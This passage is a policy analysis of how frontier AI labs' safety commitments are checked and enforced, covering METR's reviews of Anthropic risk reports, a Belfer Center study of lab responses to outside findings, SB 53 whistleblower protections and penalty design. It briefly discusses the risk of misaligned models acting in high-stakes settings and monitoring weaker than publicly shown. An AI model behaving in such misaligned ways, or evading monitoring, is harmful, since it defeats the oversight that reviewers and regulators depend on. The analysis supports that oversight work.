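Outside reviewers can find problems that a lab has missed or has a reason to understate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. The company gave METR non-public material to check this claim. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support it. By May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines described in an updated version of the review,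 so the criticism seems to have had some effect.

METR was more critical of Anthropic's next report, published in August. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three dangers the report covers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR examined the first in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

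Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving reviewers private access. But METR wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk, so even a well-informed reviewer can't bring q close to 1.

The review also didn't oblige Anthropic to change anything. Under the company's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic filed for its IPO six days after METR published its criticism. The criticism may have led some investors to value the shares less, but it didn't stop the company from going ahead with the sale.

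The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) suggests that labs often don't publicly answer outside findings. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation groups published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings about a possible safety hazard at an identifiable company, and 179 met their criteria for a significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of those 179 (86%).

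A company counted as having responded only if it documented a specific fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and attributed it to the finding. A lab that fixed a flaw without announcing it would count as not having responded, so the true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86%, perhaps much lower. Labs have some reason to be discreet about security flaws, but outsiders can't distinguish a lab that quietly acts on a finding from one that ignores it, so they can't give the first lab credit for the repair.

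Governments rarely added pressure. Casper and colleagues documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compare this with industries such as drugs, transportation and finance, where regulators have formal powers to demand a response and check that the company has fixed the problem. Most of the 211 findings weren't broken promises, so the study doesn't measure how often labs break commitments without consequences. It does suggest that publicly reporting a problem often isn't enough, because L may be small even when q is large.

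Employees can reveal breaches that no outside tester would see. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against employees who report safety concerns, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and tell whistleblowers what happens to their reports, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025). Steptoe notes that whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue the company without waiting for the attorney general. These protections mainly cover staff whose jobs involve assessing or managing serious safety risks, so a salesperson who learns of a breach may not qualify.

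Even a small change in employees' willingness to report a breach could substantially change the chance that someone does. If ten people know about one and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 40%. If each has a 10% chance, it rises to 65%. This assumes that they decide independently, but a culture of silence would affect all ten. Even so, a lab may hesitate to break a commitment if it knows that ten people could report it.

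Someone then has to compare the report, audit or leak with the text of the promise. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, clearer wording would have shown within a day whether OpenAI had broken its promise. SB 53's good-faith exemption makes clear wording more important, because a lab that has read its own vague text generously can argue that its claim of compliance was reasonable.

### Would harsher penalties mean fewer promises?

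If breaking a promise becomes more expensive, a lab can respond by promising less. Suppose two labs are each considering a public promise to finish a safeguard by a certain date. One has a 95% chance of meeting the date and the other has an 80% chance, and the goodwill from making the promise is worth $10 million to each. If missing the date costs $30 million, the expected penalties are $1.5 million and $6 million, so both labs make the promise. If missing it costs $100 million, the expected penalties rise to $5 million and $20 million, so only the first lab makes the promise.

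The public can rely more on the one remaining promise, but it loses one that the second lab would probably have kept. Without a public date to work toward, that lab may take longer to build the safeguard or never build it, which is a real loss if the promise was meant partly to push the lab to act.

Anthropic's documents give the objection some support. Their language about delaying releases is weakest in the prospectus, where a false statement could hurt the company most. Anthropic has also separated its legal obligations from its voluntary commitments. Its Transparency Hub lists a Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with SB 53, beside the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still describes as voluntary. If the compliance framework is the only one SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow, the company could miss a roadmap goal without violating that requirement. The arrangement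 limits what the state can enforce, but it also lets Anthropic keep setting ambitious goals that its lawyers might otherwise have removed.

The larger retreat is harder to explain by penalties. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all made exceptions for rivals' behavior by April 2025, and California didn't enact SB 53 until that September. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic did drop its general promise to pause, but the reasons GovAI describes were mainly about competitors and feasibility. A $1 million fine also seems an unlikely reason to drop a promise that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars to keep.

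A law can also limit how far labs retreat by requiring them to say something. Software firms can respond to a harsh penalty by announcing nothing, but a large developer in California must publish a framework, and the EU specifies some of what its developers must do. The EU also rewards promises somewhat, since the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code of practice when it sets a fine. Labs could still fill a mandatory framework with vague language, so the requirement works only if regulators insist on promises that someone can check.

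Another reply is to penalize concealment more than lateness. A lab that misses a date because the work proved difficult could avoid punishment by reporting the delay and the reason. A lab that hid the delay, or claimed to have run a test it had skipped, would face a heavy penalty. The labs in the example above could then both promise the safeguard, since they would face little penalty for a delay they reported honestly. Sharma suggests something similar for decisions to override a pause, recommending that the company name the person responsible and record the reasons before it releases the model.

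SB 53 already works partly this way, because a lab can change its framework if it publishes the change and a reason. Such a rule would have exposed many of the corporate climate targets that disappeared without explanation. But the lab has 30 days to publish, so it could weaken a safeguard requirement, release a model under the new wording the same day, and tell the public four weeks later. Requiring notice before the change takes effect would put little burden on an honest lab and would give people who had relied on the old wording time to object.
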